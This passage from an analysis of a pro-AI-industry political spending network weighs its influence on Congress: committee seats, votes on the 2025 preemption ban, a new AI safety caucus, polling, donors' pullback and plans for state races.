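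Congress will not formally fill its committees until January, so the network's allies on them are not yet known. The House Energy and Commerce Committee matters most because it handles much of the legislation on technology and interstate business. Rob Menendez of New Jersey, whom the network supported in his primary, served on it in the outgoing Congress. Emilia Sykes of Ohio, a Democrat the network also supported, served on the House Science Committee. Both committees will have Democratic chairs from January. So will the Senate Commerce Committee, which has been led by Ted Cruz, the senator behind the 2025 ban. A new select or joint committee could take over some of their work, and party leaders would choose its members.

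Several of the network's candidates were already in the House in May 2025, when it passed the budget bill containing the ten-year ban by 215 votes to 214. Their votes followed party lines:

- **For the bill:** Andy Barr, Kevin Hern, Julia Letlow and Nathaniel Moran, all Republicans. The network later backed the first three for the Senate.
- **Against it:** Menendez, Sykes, Ritchie Torres, Joseph Morelle, Jimmy Panetta, Val Hoyle and Jared Moskowitz, all Democrats.

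These votes are weak evidence of legislators' views on AI. The bill was mostly about taxes and spending, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had voted for it without knowing about the ban. The network's money can't have influenced the votes, because the network launched three months later.

The same caution applies to future votes, because the network looked for candidates who already agreed with it. One was Jessica Steinmann in Texas, whose campaign website called for less AI regulation. If she votes for preemption, she will be doing what she told voters she would do. The evidence of influence would be stronger if a member changed position after receiving the network's help, or if a group of Democrats accepted preemption with weak safeguards while most of their party refused.

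The clearest action so far by someone the network backed conflicts with the network's aims, at least on the surface. Moran, who received $200,000, is launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. Newsweek described it as the first caucus in Congress to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI.

Moran had already co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so he hasn't changed sides. The caucus may also cause the network few problems. Whitesides described doing nothing or banning AI as "a false choice", and Vlasto has also asked for "strong and smart guardrails". The industry could benefit more from a group that drafts moderate bills than from one that opposes every bill and loses.

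### Do lawmakers fear the network less?

Many politicians have spoken against the industry since 3 November, including Slotkin, Hickenlooper and Van Hollen. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont declared a national emergency over AI and called for a ban on superintelligence. None of them seems worried about an AI super PAC.

But the network was more likely to frighten other members of Congress. Sanders was criticising large companies long before the network existed, and neither he nor Slotkin faces re-election until 2030. House members would be a better test, because all of them face voters in 2028 and many could lose a primary to a well-funded challenger. Whitesides and Beyer started their caucus anyway, although its aims are too moderate to make them obvious targets.

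The new statements have other plausible causes. Democrats now have the votes to bring bills to the floor, so they have more reason to say what they want. They also think the public agrees with them. In exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, over half of respondents named AI and data centers as a crucial or major reason for their vote. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI systems. The exit polls may overstate how much AI mattered, and Smith wrote that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Still, politicians respond to polls like these whether or not they are accurate.

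Part of the industry is also asking for rules. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted "an intense time for AI legislation" over the next few months and promised to campaign for strong guardrails. A senator who supports regulation can therefore, like Bores, expect help from one set of AI donors if another attacks.

Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, doubts that much has changed. Replying to Amodei, he complained that technology executives write their own regulations and fund politicians through PACs. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. He gave no example from the weeks since the election, but the kind of pressure he described works in private, so it would not show up in speeches.

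Recorded votes would be better evidence than the speeches or Massie's suspicion. The first useful ones will probably come in committee, on amendments that weaken audits or protect state laws. If members from safe seats vote for strict rules there, knowing that the network could fund a primary challenger in 2028, then the warning it tried to send through the Bores race no longer deters them much.

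### The next campaign

Stan reported two days after the election that Public First had called the results "a crushing blow". That description was also useful for Public First's fundraising, because a group that can claim to have beaten the industry has a better case for new donations. Public First had told CNBC in July that it planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms.

The network's future depends largely on Andreessen and Horowitz, who supplied about two-thirds of its super PACs' money. Greg Brockman has said he won't give the second half of his pledge. The roughly $20 million left over would pay for a campaign in early House primaries, but it is far less than the $141 million Fairshake reported holding in 2025, after its victories the year before. The size of that fund was part of the threat Fairshake posed.

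The super PACs' year-end reports, due on 31 January 2027, will show any gifts from the last weeks of the year. They won't show gifts to the nonprofit Build American AI, so a donor who wanted to avoid Brockman's difficulties could keep paying for the network's advertising through it.

Before the election, Hashim predicted a "much more partisan" plan for 2028. The results make that plan riskier, because until then the network needs Democratic votes for any national law, and a campaign to restore Republican majorities would give Democrats a reason to refuse. But the network has already spent far more on Republicans than on Democrats, and a Republican Congress would probably offer it better terms.

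State politics may matter sooner. Without a federal law, state legislatures remain free to pass their own, so the network has a reason to spend more on contests like the Florida governor's race, where it put $3 million. Its record in New York suggests that it might try to soften state laws as well as block them. Vlasto told CNBC that the network supported the final version of the RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the bill's reporting requirements and penalties. Most state legislatures begin their sessions in January, at about the same time as the new Congress.
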